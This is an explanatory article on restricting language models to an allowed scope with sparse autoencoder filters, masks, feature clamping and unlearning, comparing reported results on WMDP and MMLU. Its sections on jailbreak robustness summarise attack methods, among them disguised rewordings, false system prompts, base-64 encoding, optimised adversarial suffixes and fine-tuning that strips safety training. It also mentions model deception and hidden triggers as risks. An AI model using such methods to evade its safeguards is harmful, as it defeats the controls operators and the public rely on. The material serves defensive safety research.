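# Restricting AI models to safe behaviour with sparsity and masks

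## What does it mean to scope a model, and what does sparsity add?

Scoping a language model means limiting it to the tasks or knowledge that its deployment needs. A shop that wants a customer-service chatbot will usually take a general model, trained on a vast sample of the internet, and add a system prompt. This is an instruction placed before every conversation, in this case to discuss only deliveries and refunds. The same model can also answer questions about virology, which the shop doesn't need but an occasional visitor to its website might want to use.

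The instruction alone does not reliably keep many models within their role. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues describe how strangers got the customer chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to write Python scripts at the dealer's expense. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to give 20 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) 21 narrow roles, then asked them 3,351 off-topic questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 refused about a quarter of the questions. Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen-3 refused 99%, but only 29% after another model reworded the same questions to look like part of the job.

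Some closed models did far better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, refused at least 95% of the plain questions and at least 95% of the disguised ones. So a good model with a good prompt can mostly keep to its role, although Lei and colleagues still found a rewording that got flagship closed models to help with coding. Even when a model reliably refuses, it still has the virology knowledge. Scoping, as used here, aims to make the ability unavailable, so that safety does not depend on the model refusing to use it.

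### Knowing only what the job requires

Stephen Casper's *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023) argues that an AI system in a high-stakes setting should have only the knowledge its application requires. Developers can patch the failures they find in testing, but the hard part of AI safety is preventing failures that nobody can provoke, or even imagine, before deployment. These could come from a hidden trigger in the training data, deception by the model, or a misuse that nobody foresaw. Developers don't need to predict such a failure if the model lacks the ability it would require.

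Casper accepts that many AI systems will need broad abilities and claims only that none needs every ability. The candidates for removal are facts (such as the ingredients of a weapon), skills (such as writing certain kinds of code) and tendencies (such as manipulating people). In a comment on Casper's post, Roger Dearnaley raised a fair objection to removing the last two. A model that no longer understands deceit at all cannot detect when a user is deceiving it, and the microbiology that helps someone culture a pathogen for a weapon also helps someone make a vaccine. This objection is serious for a research assistant but matters very little for a chatbot that handles refunds.

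The idea resembles an older one in computer security, the principle of least privilege. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines this as the principle that a system should restrict the access of users, and of processes acting for them, to the minimum necessary for their assigned tasks. For example, if a payroll clerk's account can open only the payroll files, a thief who steals the clerk's password can't use it to open anything else.

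A language model has no files to lock, so it is less obvious what "access" means inside one. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining a model's privilege as the set of internal computations it can reach while it processes a request. Lowering privilege then shrinks the set of functions the model can compute at all. Training a model to refuse leaves that set unchanged and adds a learned policy against using part of it.

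Allow-list scoping specifies what the model keeps and restricts everything else by default, while deny-list scoping specifies what it must lose and leaves everything else in place. Casper calls the first passive scoping and the second active scoping. Hernandez's MIT thesis, *On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks* (2025), also uses the word "passive" and builds allow-list filters out of sparse features.

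Security engineers prefer to deny by default, and their reason applies to models too. If an allow-list omits an ability the shop's chatbot needs, customers complain and someone fixes it, whereas an ability missing from a deny-list stays available and nobody notices until somebody uses it. Hernandez likewise argues that developers cannot anticipate every attack and every undesirable ability. But allow-lists are hard to write because people are bad at saying what a job involves. Handling refunds takes grammar, dates, arithmetic and some tact with angry customers, and few of these would appear in a product manager's specification. For a general assistant, the list of wanted abilities has no obvious end.

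Much deny-list work is called unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data. The researcher supplies a forget set, which represents the ability the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents the abilities it should keep. A common test is WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A common baseline is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which scrambles the model's internal signals on the forget set. RMU is a post-hoc method, meaning it works on an already trained model.

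### Why refusal training leaves the ability in place

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case examples of refusals. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples, but it does not directly supervise the computation that produces those outputs. A modest change can be enough, in which the model learns to detect requests like those in the examples and refuse them, but keeps the mechanisms that would have produced the answers. Casper interprets several studies of models' internals this way, and likens fine-tuning to learning a thin wrapper around general-purpose mechanisms.

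If that picture is right, a request that does not resemble the forbidden examples should get past the wrapper, and a little more training should remove the wrapper. Researchers have seen both. By late 2023, Casper had stopped keeping a list of papers on jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) because there were so many, and one group had extracted bomb-making instructions from GPT-4. Other groups undid leading models' safety training by fine-tuning them, in one case on as few as ten examples and in some cases on harmless data.

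Those results are three years old, and defences have improved since. Delcourt and colleagues report that Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, separate models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs, cut the success rate of jailbreaks to between 0.25% and 1%. That may well be good enough for a model behind a company's interface, but the classifiers protect a model only when it is run with them. Anyone who obtains the weights also gets the unwanted ability, because, as Rauba and colleagues point out, the relevant computations remain encoded in the weights after alignment training, output filtering and even direct steering of internal signals.

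### The parts of a model, and three kinds of sparsity

Removing an ability from a model requires knowing which parts of the model could be removed. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The model's layers, also called blocks, update these lists one after another. The numbers the model computes for a particular text are its activations. Its weights are the numbers set during training, which stay the same from one text to the next.

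Each block has two main parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another. For example, a head can copy information about a name to the position of a pronoun that refers to it. The feedforward part then works on each position separately. Its hidden units are called neurons, and a neuron's activation is a single number. The blocks read from and add to a running list of numbers called the residual stream.

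Some models replace the single feedforward part with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. Delcourt and colleagues warn that, despite the name, these experts are not specialists in subjects, and that the design exists so that only a fraction of the network runs for each token. We therefore cannot assume that a model has a virology expert that could be switched off.

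Sparsity means that only a few of many possible units are active, or non-zero, for a given input or task. The word covers three different situations, and they give a designer different things to remove:

- Sparse activations. For a given text, most units are at zero and a few are on. If different topics switch on different units, one can block the units that belong to a topic.
- Sparse weights. Most connections are zero whatever the text, either because training made them so or because someone pruned them. Pruning a network to keep its performance on chosen tasks tends to remove its other abilities, as Casper notes, which is a defect for most purposes and the whole point for scoping.
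- Sparse use of modules. The model, or a given task, uses only a few of the available heads, experts or blocks. The pieces are large, so there are fewer of them to examine, but each is likely to do more than one job.

Sparsity narrows the set of units that might carry out each function, which gives a better chance of removing one function without removing another. It does not make a model safe by itself, because a very sparse network can still use the same few units to answer questions about refunds and questions about viruses.

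### Sparse autoencoders

Ordinary neurons are poorly suited to this purpose because many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they activate for several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition. A layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but if most concepts are absent from most texts, the network can represent many more concepts by giving them directions that overlap slightly, with little harm from interference. Each concept would then be spread across many neurons, and switching off any one neuron would damage several concepts.

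A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on the activations of small models from the Pythia family, mostly with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Write x for an activation vector. An encoder turns it into a longer vector z:

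z = ReLU(Mx + b)

Here M is a learned matrix, b a learned offset, and ReLU an operation that replaces every negative number with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = Mᵀz = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ

Each fᵢ is a row of M, a fixed direction called a feature, and zᵢ says how strongly that feature is present. (Some SAEs use separate matrices for the two steps.) In the 70-million-parameter model x has 512 entries, so a dictionary twice that size has 1,024 features. Training minimises

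‖x − x̂‖² + α‖z‖₁

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. The reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the features do not account for.

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether SAE features have identifiable meanings by having GPT-4 describe each feature from samples of text that activated it, then measuring how well a language model could use the description to predict the feature's activity on other text. SAE features scored much better on average than neurons did, but the scores varied widely. Among the first five features in one layer, the correlations between predicted and actual activity ran from 0.57 (for a feature that activated on the number 5, with some personal names and nouns mixed in) down to −0.11,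 and the advantage over other methods shrank to almost nothing in the final layer. In one of the clearest cases, a feature activated on apostrophes, and subtracting it from the residual stream mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next. Scoping needs this kind of precision, but for much more complex subjects, such as virology.

### Masks

A mask is a set of multipliers, usually 0 or 1, that determines which features, units or weights take part in a computation. It is applied by elementwise multiplication, so each entry of the mask multiplies the entry in the same position. If z = (0, 2.1, 0, 0.7) and m = (1, 0, 1, 1), the masked vector m ⊙ z is (0, 0, 0, 0.7). The second feature was active and no longer contributes. Setting a component to zero or deleting it is called ablation. Masks can also be applied to neurons, individual weights, or the whole output of a head or an expert.

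With an SAE there is one further choice, and it matters more than it might seem to. A designer can pass on only the features that the mask keeps:

x′ = m₁z₁f₁ + m₂z₂f₂ + … + mₙzₙfₙ

This throws away the reconstruction error along with the blocked features. Or the designer can start from the original activation and subtract only the blocked features, which gives

x′ = m₁z₁f₁ + m₂z₂f₂ + … + mₙzₙfₙ + e

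The second way, which Cunningham and colleagues used to edit features, leaves the error unchanged. It fits a deny-list, while the first way fits an allow-list because it removes by default anything the dictionary failed to describe.

Both filters have a drawback, because the SAE's reconstruction error contains some information the model uses. Replacing activations with the SAE's reconstruction makes a model worse at predicting text even when the mask blocks nothing. *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, an MIT master's thesis, reports that fine-tuning the surrounding model to work with a frozen SAE closed only 30% to 55% of that gap. An allow-list filter therefore makes the model somewhat worse even at the tasks it is supposed to protect. A deny-list filter avoids this loss by keeping the error, but it also lets through any unwanted information the error may hold.

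### The hypothesis underneath, and how a scope can fail

All of these methods rest on the hypothesis that unwanted functions depend on some components that the wanted functions don't need. The two can still share other components. For example, an answer about refunds and an answer about viruses both need English grammar, so the components for grammar can stay.

There is some evidence for this in small models. Rauba and colleagues took a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, rebuilt its feedforward parts so that they could reduce each block's capacity separately, and tested it on five school and university subjects. Most reductions had a negligible effect, but a few lowered scores in particular subjects without affecting the others. The same may not hold in a frontier model, or for skills less clearly defined than answering chemistry questions.

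*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) argues that harmful knowledge is hard to separate from the rest because knowledge in a model is entangled and, in fields such as chemistry and cybersecurity, harmful and beneficial uses draw on much the same knowledge. Even if the components could be separated perfectly, the paper adds, a model that has lost a particular synthesis route may be able to work it out again from the harmless chemistry it retains. A model that reasons better presumably has more ways to do this, which is another reason for caution about results from small models. Gradient routing, a training method that lets chosen data update only chosen parts of the network, tries to create the separation rather than find it afterwards, but it doesn't prevent a model from combining harmless knowledge into something harmful.

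A scope can fail in four ways. First, the mask can remove something the deployment needs, so that the shop's chatbot gets worse at refunds. Second, the mask can miss some of the components behind the unwanted ability, so that the ability still shows up in an ordinary test. Third, the ability can be absent from ordinary tests but return with certain inputs, such as a jailbreak, a question in a rarer language, or a prompt that includes a few relevant papers. Fourth, someone who can fine-tune the model can restore the ability with a small amount of data, which researchers call relearning.

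Casper adds that any method should beat a baseline, the unscoped model with a prompt asking it to pretend that it does not know. In 2023 Casper thought this baseline was easy to beat. It has since become harder to beat, at least for models that refuse 95% or more of off-topic questions with only a system prompt. A mask that withstands jailbreaks and further training no better than such a prompt is hardly worth the loss in usefulness.

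## Can a model be held to an allowed task by keeping only the features that task uses?

An allow-list filter made from SAE features is simple to describe. Suppose the shop has a few thousand past conversations about orders, and someone has already trained an SAE on one layer of the model's residual stream. The shop's engineers could then build the filter as follows:

1. Run the conversations through the model and record the SAE's feature values at every token.
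2. For each feature, work out the share of tokens on which it is active.
3. Pick a threshold, such as one token in a thousand. Give every feature above it a mask value of 1 and every other feature a 0.
4. When the chatbot is in use, encode each activation, multiply the result by the mask, and decode it. The later layers receive this masked reconstruction instead of the original activation.
5. Optionally, train the model a little more on the conversations with the filter in place, so that the later layers adjust to their altered input.

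Refund conversations show which features the task uses, so nobody has to write down what the task involves or supply examples of forbidden requests. Choosing the threshold still takes some judgement. If it is too low, the mask keeps features that were active by chance, for instance because one customer mentioned having the flu. If it is too high, the mask blocks features that the job needs only rarely, such as one for a customer's threat to go to court.

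If the filter runs on every token, the later layers get no information from the earlier ones except through the kept features. But the later layers keep all their own weights, so they can still supply any knowledge that the kept features are enough to call up. Filters at several layers would leave less room for this, although each SAE would add its own reconstruction error. (Rauba and colleagues avoid SAEs altogether and restrict the computation by lowering the rank of the weight matrices.)

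### What to do with the reconstruction error

An invented example shows why it matters whether we drop the reconstruction error or add it back. Suppose an SAE has four features, where f₁ stands for the wording of a question, f₂ for refunds, f₃ for viruses and f₄ for laboratory work. The activation has five numbers. To keep the arithmetic easy, each feature lies along its own position among the first four. In a real SAE, the features outnumber the activation's dimensions and overlap. The fifth position holds quantities, such as dates and temperatures, and the SAE has no feature for it.

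In the shop's conversations f₁ and f₂ are often active and the other two almost never, so the mask is m = (1, 1, 0, 0). Now a visitor asks at what temperature to grow a virus in a laboratory:

- original activation: x = (1, 0, 2, 1, 0.5)
- feature values: z = (1, 0, 1.8, 0.9)
- reconstruction: x̂ = (1, 0, 1.8, 0.9, 0)
- reconstruction error: e = x − x̂ = (0, 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5)
- filtered, error dropped: x′ = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
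- filtered, error added back: x′ = (1, 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5)

With the error dropped, the later layers receive only the information that somebody asked a question. Adding the error back also gives them the quantity at full strength. Because the SAE slightly underestimated viruses and laboratory work, the error also carries a faint trace of both, which later layers may be able to amplify.

Dropping the error can stop the chatbot from helping a real customer, such as one who asks whether 40 days is too late for a refund. For this question, x = (1, 2, 0, 0, 0.5) and z = (1, 1.8, 0, 0), so the error is (0, 0.2, 0, 0, 0.5). If the filter adds the error back, the later layers receive x exactly and the answer does not suffer. If the filter drops it, they receive (1, 1.8, 0, 0, 0), which no longer contains the number of days, so the chatbot cannot apply the shop's rule. Adding back half of the error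 would not help, because the chatbot uses the fifth number to answer both the customer and the visitor.

In real SAEs the error can be large. A common measure of reconstruction quality is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − Var(x − x̂)/Var(x), which equals 1 for a perfect reconstruction. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) reports that Llama Scope, a general-purpose set of SAEs, scored only 0.551 on chemistry text. If a filter for the shop added the error back, about 45% of the activation variance on chemistry text would get through no matter which features the mask blocked. Variance is a crude measure of usable information, but the error is not just noise. A linear function of the original activation can predict much of it, which suggests that it contains features the SAE never learned.

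A filter that adds the error back therefore amounts to a long deny-list. An allow-list has to drop the error, and whether that is practical depends on how much ability the model loses.

### The price of passing everything through an SAE

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) measured the effect of replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, without masking any features. The MMLU score of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, fell from 49.3% to 44.2%. Guessing gets 25% on that exam, so the model lost about a fifth of its margin over guessing.

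The loss also occurs in large models. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers put an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. That is a large loss for a general assistant. A refund chatbot might work just as well if it didn't need the lost ability, but an average over all text cannot show whether it did.

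One way to reduce the damage is to adapt the model to the SAE, as in step 5 above. Chen and colleagues did this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Much of the damage remained after this fine-tuning.

Another way is to train the SAE on the allowed domain alone. An SAE has a fixed number of features, and one trained on the whole internet uses most of them for common patterns. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, using activations from the 20th layer of Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. On medical text, these SAEs explained roughly 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope, Google's general-purpose SAEs for the same models. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions also harmed the model's predictions less, and the remaining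 error had less linear structure. Their features included ones for infectious mononucleosis and for fractures of the femur. The Gemma Scope features that responded to the same text included ones for the word "often" and for forms of the verb "get".

This seems the most promising idea here for allow-list scoping, although O'Neill and colleagues were aiming for interpretability, not restriction. If the filter drops the reconstruction error, a dictionary trained only on medical text is already a kind of allow-list, because it has no dedicated features for bank fraud or Python. Its other features might still represent those topics passably. An experiment would need to run off-domain text through the medical SAE and measure how much the model can still do with it.

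Delcourt and colleagues considered using SAEs for scoping but judged that training one would take too much compute, though they thought an algorithm might be able to reuse an existing one. The medical SAEs weaken this objection somewhat, since each needed only 49 million tokens of training text. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* keeps a general SAE and trains a second one on what the first misses in a single domain, using a billion tokens for each domain. SAEs can also help choose the training data for a narrow model. *FineScope* (2025) uses one to select in-domain text, then prunes the model with that text as a guide.

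### Evidence that a filter makes a model safer

Hernandez defends filters of this general type in a 2025 thesis, arguing that allow-list scoping would ease worries about loss of control as well as jailbreaks, and that researchers have neglected ways to apply it to the weights and activations of trained models. In experiments comparing SAE filters with LoRA fine-tuning and prompting, Hernandez concludes that the filters increased safety relative to both, but "leave room for improvements". The thesis's abstract supports the idea, but it doesn't include the size of the gain or the effect on the allowed task, so a developer can't judge from it whether the added safety is worth any loss in performance.

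A later result complicates such comparisons. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) found that passing activations through an SAE and dropping the reconstruction error made jailbreaks much less effective, even with nothing masked. The main attack appends a string of tokens to a harmful request, using an optimisation procedure to search for the string most likely to make the model comply. Across six open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, the median success rate of this attack fell from 55.0% to 19.05%.

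A filter could beat fine-tuning and prompting on jailbreaks even if its list of allowed features contributed nothing. The right control is the same SAE with every feature switched on. Any gain from masking over that control would be due to the list.

In Saiyed and colleagues' experiments, an SAE's protection against attacks depended on its sparsity and even more on its layer. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, attack strings optimised against the plain model worked on 0.9% of requests when about 11 features were active per token, but on 21.2% when about 310 were. They worked on 0.9% with the SAE at layer 5 and 51.4% at layer 35, compared with 77.3% for the plain model. With the SAE at layer 5, however, the model complied with 12.2% of harmful requests that had no attack string, more than with the SAE at later layers. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, this figure reached 23.9% with the SAE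 at one late layer. Apparently the reconstruction can lose some of what the model needs to refuse. An allow-list mask could make this worse, because ordinary customer conversations contain few harmful requests, so the features behind refusal may fall below the mask's threshold.

### Scoping without sparsity

A filter also has to compete with methods that need no SAE. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared several of these on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each method prompts from allowed tasks and from forbidden ones, usually 2,048 of each, and measured how often the model rejected new prompts. Their aim, which they call "scoping", is to teach a model to reject irrelevant requests. This is a weaker aim than making the ability to answer them unavailable.

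The simplest method was a system prompt. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to answer allowed prompts correctly and to say "I cannot answer that" to the others. Direct preference optimisation trained the model to favour a good response over a bad one for each prompt. A probe, a small classifier, used the unchanged model's activations to allow or block each prompt.

Circuit breakers come closest to restricting the computation. They train the model so that its activations on forbidden prompts point in a direction unrelated to the original, while its activations on allowed prompts stay the same. The model then typically answers a forbidden prompt by repeating one word. Yunis and colleagues counted this gibberish as a rejection.

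The table gives their results for Mistral-7B when the allowed tasks were six kinds of language work, such as summarising and judging sentiment. The forbidden tasks in training were arithmetic problems and working out what a described function returns. The last column covers question answering and general requests such as recipes, which were on neither list.

| Method | Allowed prompts wrongly rejected | Forbidden tasks from training rejected | Unlisted tasks rejected |
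|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference optimisation | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

The last column matters most for an allow-list. After fine-tuning, the model rejected arithmetic but rejected unlisted tasks less often than it did with a system prompt alone, so the forbidden examples in effect became a deny-list. More varied examples helped. When the allowed tasks were mathematics and programming and the six kinds of language work were the forbidden examples, the fine-tuned model rejected 52% of unlisted requests and the model with circuit breakers rejected 96%. Yunis and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works best when a developer has diverse examples of irrelevant requests, and circuit breakers work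 best when the examples are narrow.

Fine-tuning also raised the model's average score on the allowed tasks, from 0.25 to 0.46 in the experiment in the table. That gain will be hard to match with an SAE filter, because inserting an SAE into a model lowers its scores before any features are removed.

Yunis and colleagues then attacked the scoped Mistral model in seven ways. For example, they inserted a false system prompt for the forbidden task, put an innocent exchange before the forbidden request, or had another language model rewrite the request repeatedly until it got through. As defences, the system prompt and plain fine-tuning held up poorly. Circuit breakers and the probe did better, although the probe also rejected many legitimate requests, and they judged that no method was "even close to perfect". Requests encoded in base-64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) seemed to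 avoid rejection under every method, but the replies were mostly generic greetings or invalid code.

Their measurements of the model's activations suggest why the methods differed. Fine-tuning and preference optimisation changed the activations mainly at the last few tokens of a prompt, while circuit breakers changed them throughout. This fits Casper's description of fine-tuning as a thin wrapper. However, circuit breakers were harder to get right, and small changes in the number of training steps could change their performance a lot.

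Delcourt, Hernandez and colleagues ran a similar comparison on two smaller Llama 3.2 models. They allowed the science and mathematics subjects in MMLU and tried to exclude the rest. Fine-tuning hardly restricted the 3-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy in the humanities fell from 67.0% to 65.8%. A prompt telling the model to reject other subjects lowered humanities accuracy only to 51.5%. A probe lowered it to 0.6%, but also reduced accuracy in the allowed subjects from 50.7% to 43.5%. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the probe reduced accuracy in the allowed subjects much more, from 38.2% to 20.1%.

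The accuracy was as low as 0.6% because Delcourt and colleagues counted every rejected question as wrong. A model with no knowledge of the humanities would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. The model behind the probe retained all its knowledge of the subject. The researchers describe their experiments as small, and questions from a single exam are an easier test than requests from customers who disguise what they want.

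### Using SAE features to recognise off-domain requests

SAE features can also serve as the input to a detector. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, built one for the Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and like an allow-list filter it needs only in-domain examples. At each layer the detector averages the SAE's feature values over the whole text, discards features that are common in all kinds of text, and keeps the ten strongest. It then learns which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next. If feature i is among the ten at one layer, the estimated probability of feature j at the next is

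p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)

Here C(i, j) is the number of in-domain texts that contain the pair, N(i) is the total of C(i, j) over all j, and D is the number of features in the dictionary. The constant α keeps the probability of unseen pairs above zero. The score for a new text is the average of −log p over all its pairs and layers, so a high score means the text's feature pairs are unusual for in-domain texts. The operator can reject a high-scoring request or send it to a different system.

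The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC, the probability that a random off-domain text scores higher than a random in-domain one. Guessing gives 0.5. On news articles, with one topic allowed and three excluded, the detector in the smaller model scored between 0.88 and 0.98. A strong existing method, which compares the model with a copy fine-tuned on the domain, scored between 0.73 and 0.82. When the off-domain text came from a different dataset, the existing method was nearly perfect and beat the new one.

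Some of the detector's mistakes involve articles that could fit more than one topic. For example, when business news was the allowed topic, it accepted an article about Intel's higher profits that the dataset labels as science and technology.

It did much worse on CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant whose allowed domain covers 150 purposes, from banking to customer support. The AUROC fell to 0.74 in the smaller model, and a threshold that caught 95% of the off-domain requests would also have flagged 83% of the allowed ones. For the larger model, the corresponding figures were 0.84 and 48%. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the failure to SAE features that are too coarse to tell such specific purposes apart. This matters because many companies want an assistant that can do a long and varied list of small jobs.

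A detector does not change the model's computation, so the requests it accepts incur no reconstruction error, but any off-domain request it misses can use the model's full abilities. A filter introduces some error on every request, but its mask still applies to off-domain requests that nobody recognises.

One of Shaheen and Mendelson's side experiments also suggests a weakness in filters. They first scored each text by how many of its strongest features had also appeared in the in-domain data at the same layer, which is close to the information an allow-list mask uses. This gave an average AUROC of 0.84, and scoring pairs of features from neighbouring layers raised it to 0.92. So off-domain text often uses features that are already on the list, and it differs from in-domain text partly in how those features combine. A mask that switches features on and off one at a time cannot block a combination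 of allowed features.

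## Can dangerous knowledge be suppressed by blocking the features that carry it?

A deny-list filter starts from examples of the subject to remove, whereas an allow-list filter starts from examples of the permitted work. Suppose the shop doesn't mind what its chatbot discusses, as long as it cannot help anyone make a virus more dangerous. Its engineers would collect a forget set of virology papers and a retain set of other text. They would then find the SAE features that are active much more often on the forget set than on the retain set, and interfere with them whenever they activate. The filter leaves every other feature alone and keeps the reconstruction error, so most requests run through an unchanged model.

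Researchers have tested feature blocking mainly on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the biology and cybersecurity parts of the WMDP benchmark. According to *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), these contain 1,273 and 1,987 questions respectively.

### Choosing the features

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, used a simple selection rule. Let F(j) be the share of forget-set tokens on which feature j is active, and R(j) the share of retain-set tokens. The deny-list is then

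S = the N features with the largest F(j), among those with R(j) ≤ θ

The threshold θ might be 0.01, or 1% of tokens. Here is an invented example with N = 2:

| Feature | F(j) | R(j) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific prose | 30% | 3% | Discarded, too common in the retain set |
| Viruses | 6% | 0.4% | Selected |
| Laboratory cultures | 4% | 0.2% | Selected |
| Natural selection | 2% | 0.1% | Passes the threshold, ranks third |
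| Smallpox | 0.05% | 0.001% | Passes the threshold, ranks last |

The rule favours features that are common in the forget set. The smallpox feature may matter most for safety, but it comes last because few of the papers are about smallpox.

Counting tokens also ignores how strongly a feature is active. One feature that Farrell and colleagues studied responds to text about natural selection and adaptation. Its value peaked at 10.88 on WMDP text but only at 2.6 on ordinary web text. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, take strength into account by comparing mean squared activations:

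ratio(j) = (mean of zⱼ² on the forget set) / (mean of zⱼ² on the retain set)

This method keeps the features whose ratio is in the top 5%, then takes the 10 to 20 that are strongest on the forget set. At equal clamping strengths, WMDP-Bio accuracy was 8% lower on average with this selection than with the token-counting rule.

The choice of retain set probably matters as much as the formula. Both studies contrasted papers related to bioweapons with Wikipedia articles, which will pick out features for biology in general as well as for dangerous biology. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) used harmless biology as the retain set instead, which should preserve more of the model's ordinary biology knowledge.

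### Why zeroing a feature is not enough

The obvious next step is to set the selected features to zero. Farrell and colleagues found that this did almost nothing, and used a negative value instead:

z′ⱼ = −c if feature j is in S and zⱼ > 0; otherwise z′ⱼ = zⱼ

Clamping means setting a feature to a fixed value. One example uses a question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The answer is that human activity creates selective pressure, and the natural-selection feature is active on that option. With the feature set to zero, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model still gave the right answer a probability above 99%. That probability began to fall at values between −10 and −15, and by about −20 the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 99%. The clamp worked for 19 of the 24 possible orders of the four options.

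The effective value is therefore about minus two times the feature's highest value. This is a strong push in the opposite direction, and the model ended up confidently wrong rather than ignorant. Zeroing probably fails because other features carry much of the same information. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports a similar failure on a different task, where zeroing four features left the rate of an unwanted behaviour at 88%, and attributes it to the behaviour being spread over many features.

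Farrell and colleagues then clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at once in a newer Gemma model of about the same size, and compared clamping with RMU. Both methods could reach similar WMDP-Bio scores, but clamping did more damage on unrelated MMLU questions and less to the model's predictions on ordinary web text. They concluded that either the SAEs or the way of intervening would have to improve before clamping could compete with fine-tuning.

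### Intervening only when the subject comes up

A plain clamp reacts to single tokens, so a history question that mentions a plague can trigger it. Khoriaty and colleagues noticed that few features in their SAE were ever exactly zero, so they raised the activation threshold to keep weak activations from triggering the clamp. In a second version, the selected features only detect the dangerous subject, and the clamp acts instead on one feature associated with refusal.

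On all 1,273 biology questions, the first version of clamping lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 58.60% to 29.85%, slightly below the 31.50% that RMU reached. But it also lowered accuracy on four MMLU subjects by about two points, while RMU did not lower it at all. The second version reduced biology accuracy further, to 27.18%, but lowered MMLU accuracy by nearly four points. I would call this a draw, though RMU used Wikipedia articles as its retain set, while clamping used harmless biology material. Khoriaty and colleagues say this difference probably gave clamping a slight advantage on subjects close to biology.

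Muhamed and colleagues look at the whole text before deciding whether to intervene. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, computes the share of tokens on which at least one listed feature is active:

ρ(x) = (tokens in x with at least one feature from S active) / (all tokens in x)

The threshold is usually the 95th percentile of ρ on the retain set. For example, if 95% of retain texts score below 0.12, a 40-token question in which 10 tokens count towards ρ scores 0.25 and triggers the clamp. The clamp sets all the listed features to −c at every token, including tokens where they were inactive. A text below the threshold passes through unchanged.

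Strong clamping removed the biology answers, but without the threshold it also lowered MMLU accuracy. The threshold kept MMLU accuracy above 99% of the original. In the main comparison, on the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell to 29.64%, compared with 50.00% for RMU and 59.22% for the clamping method of Farrell and colleagues.

These percentages cover only the 522 of 1,273 questions that the original model answers correctly in all 24 orders of the options. This filter, which Farrell and colleagues also used, removes lucky guesses and sets the original model's score to 100% by construction. The 20-point gap is about 106 questions. It would be about 8 points on the full benchmark if the two methods did equally well on the remaining 751 questions.

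The figures also depend on how much damage the researchers allowed. Muhamed and colleagues follow *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, and report the lowest WMDP score among settings that keep at least 99% of MMLU accuracy. RMU might have removed more knowledge under a looser limit. Even so, the result reverses the earlier ranking under nearly the same test, and the comparison with and without the threshold suggests a plausible reason for the reversal.

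A bigger worry is that the MMLU test for the biology experiment covered only history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so a model could lose most of its harmless biology and still score above 99%. In one variant, Muhamed and colleagues used no forget set and chose 20 features by searching published feature descriptions for "Biology". This also beat RMU, but a filter built that way targets all of biology, which would be acceptable for the shop but not for a university.

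### Turning the features into a weight change

A clamp is extra code that runs alongside the model. Khoriaty and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can leave it out. Two later methods instead use SAE features to decide how to change the weights.

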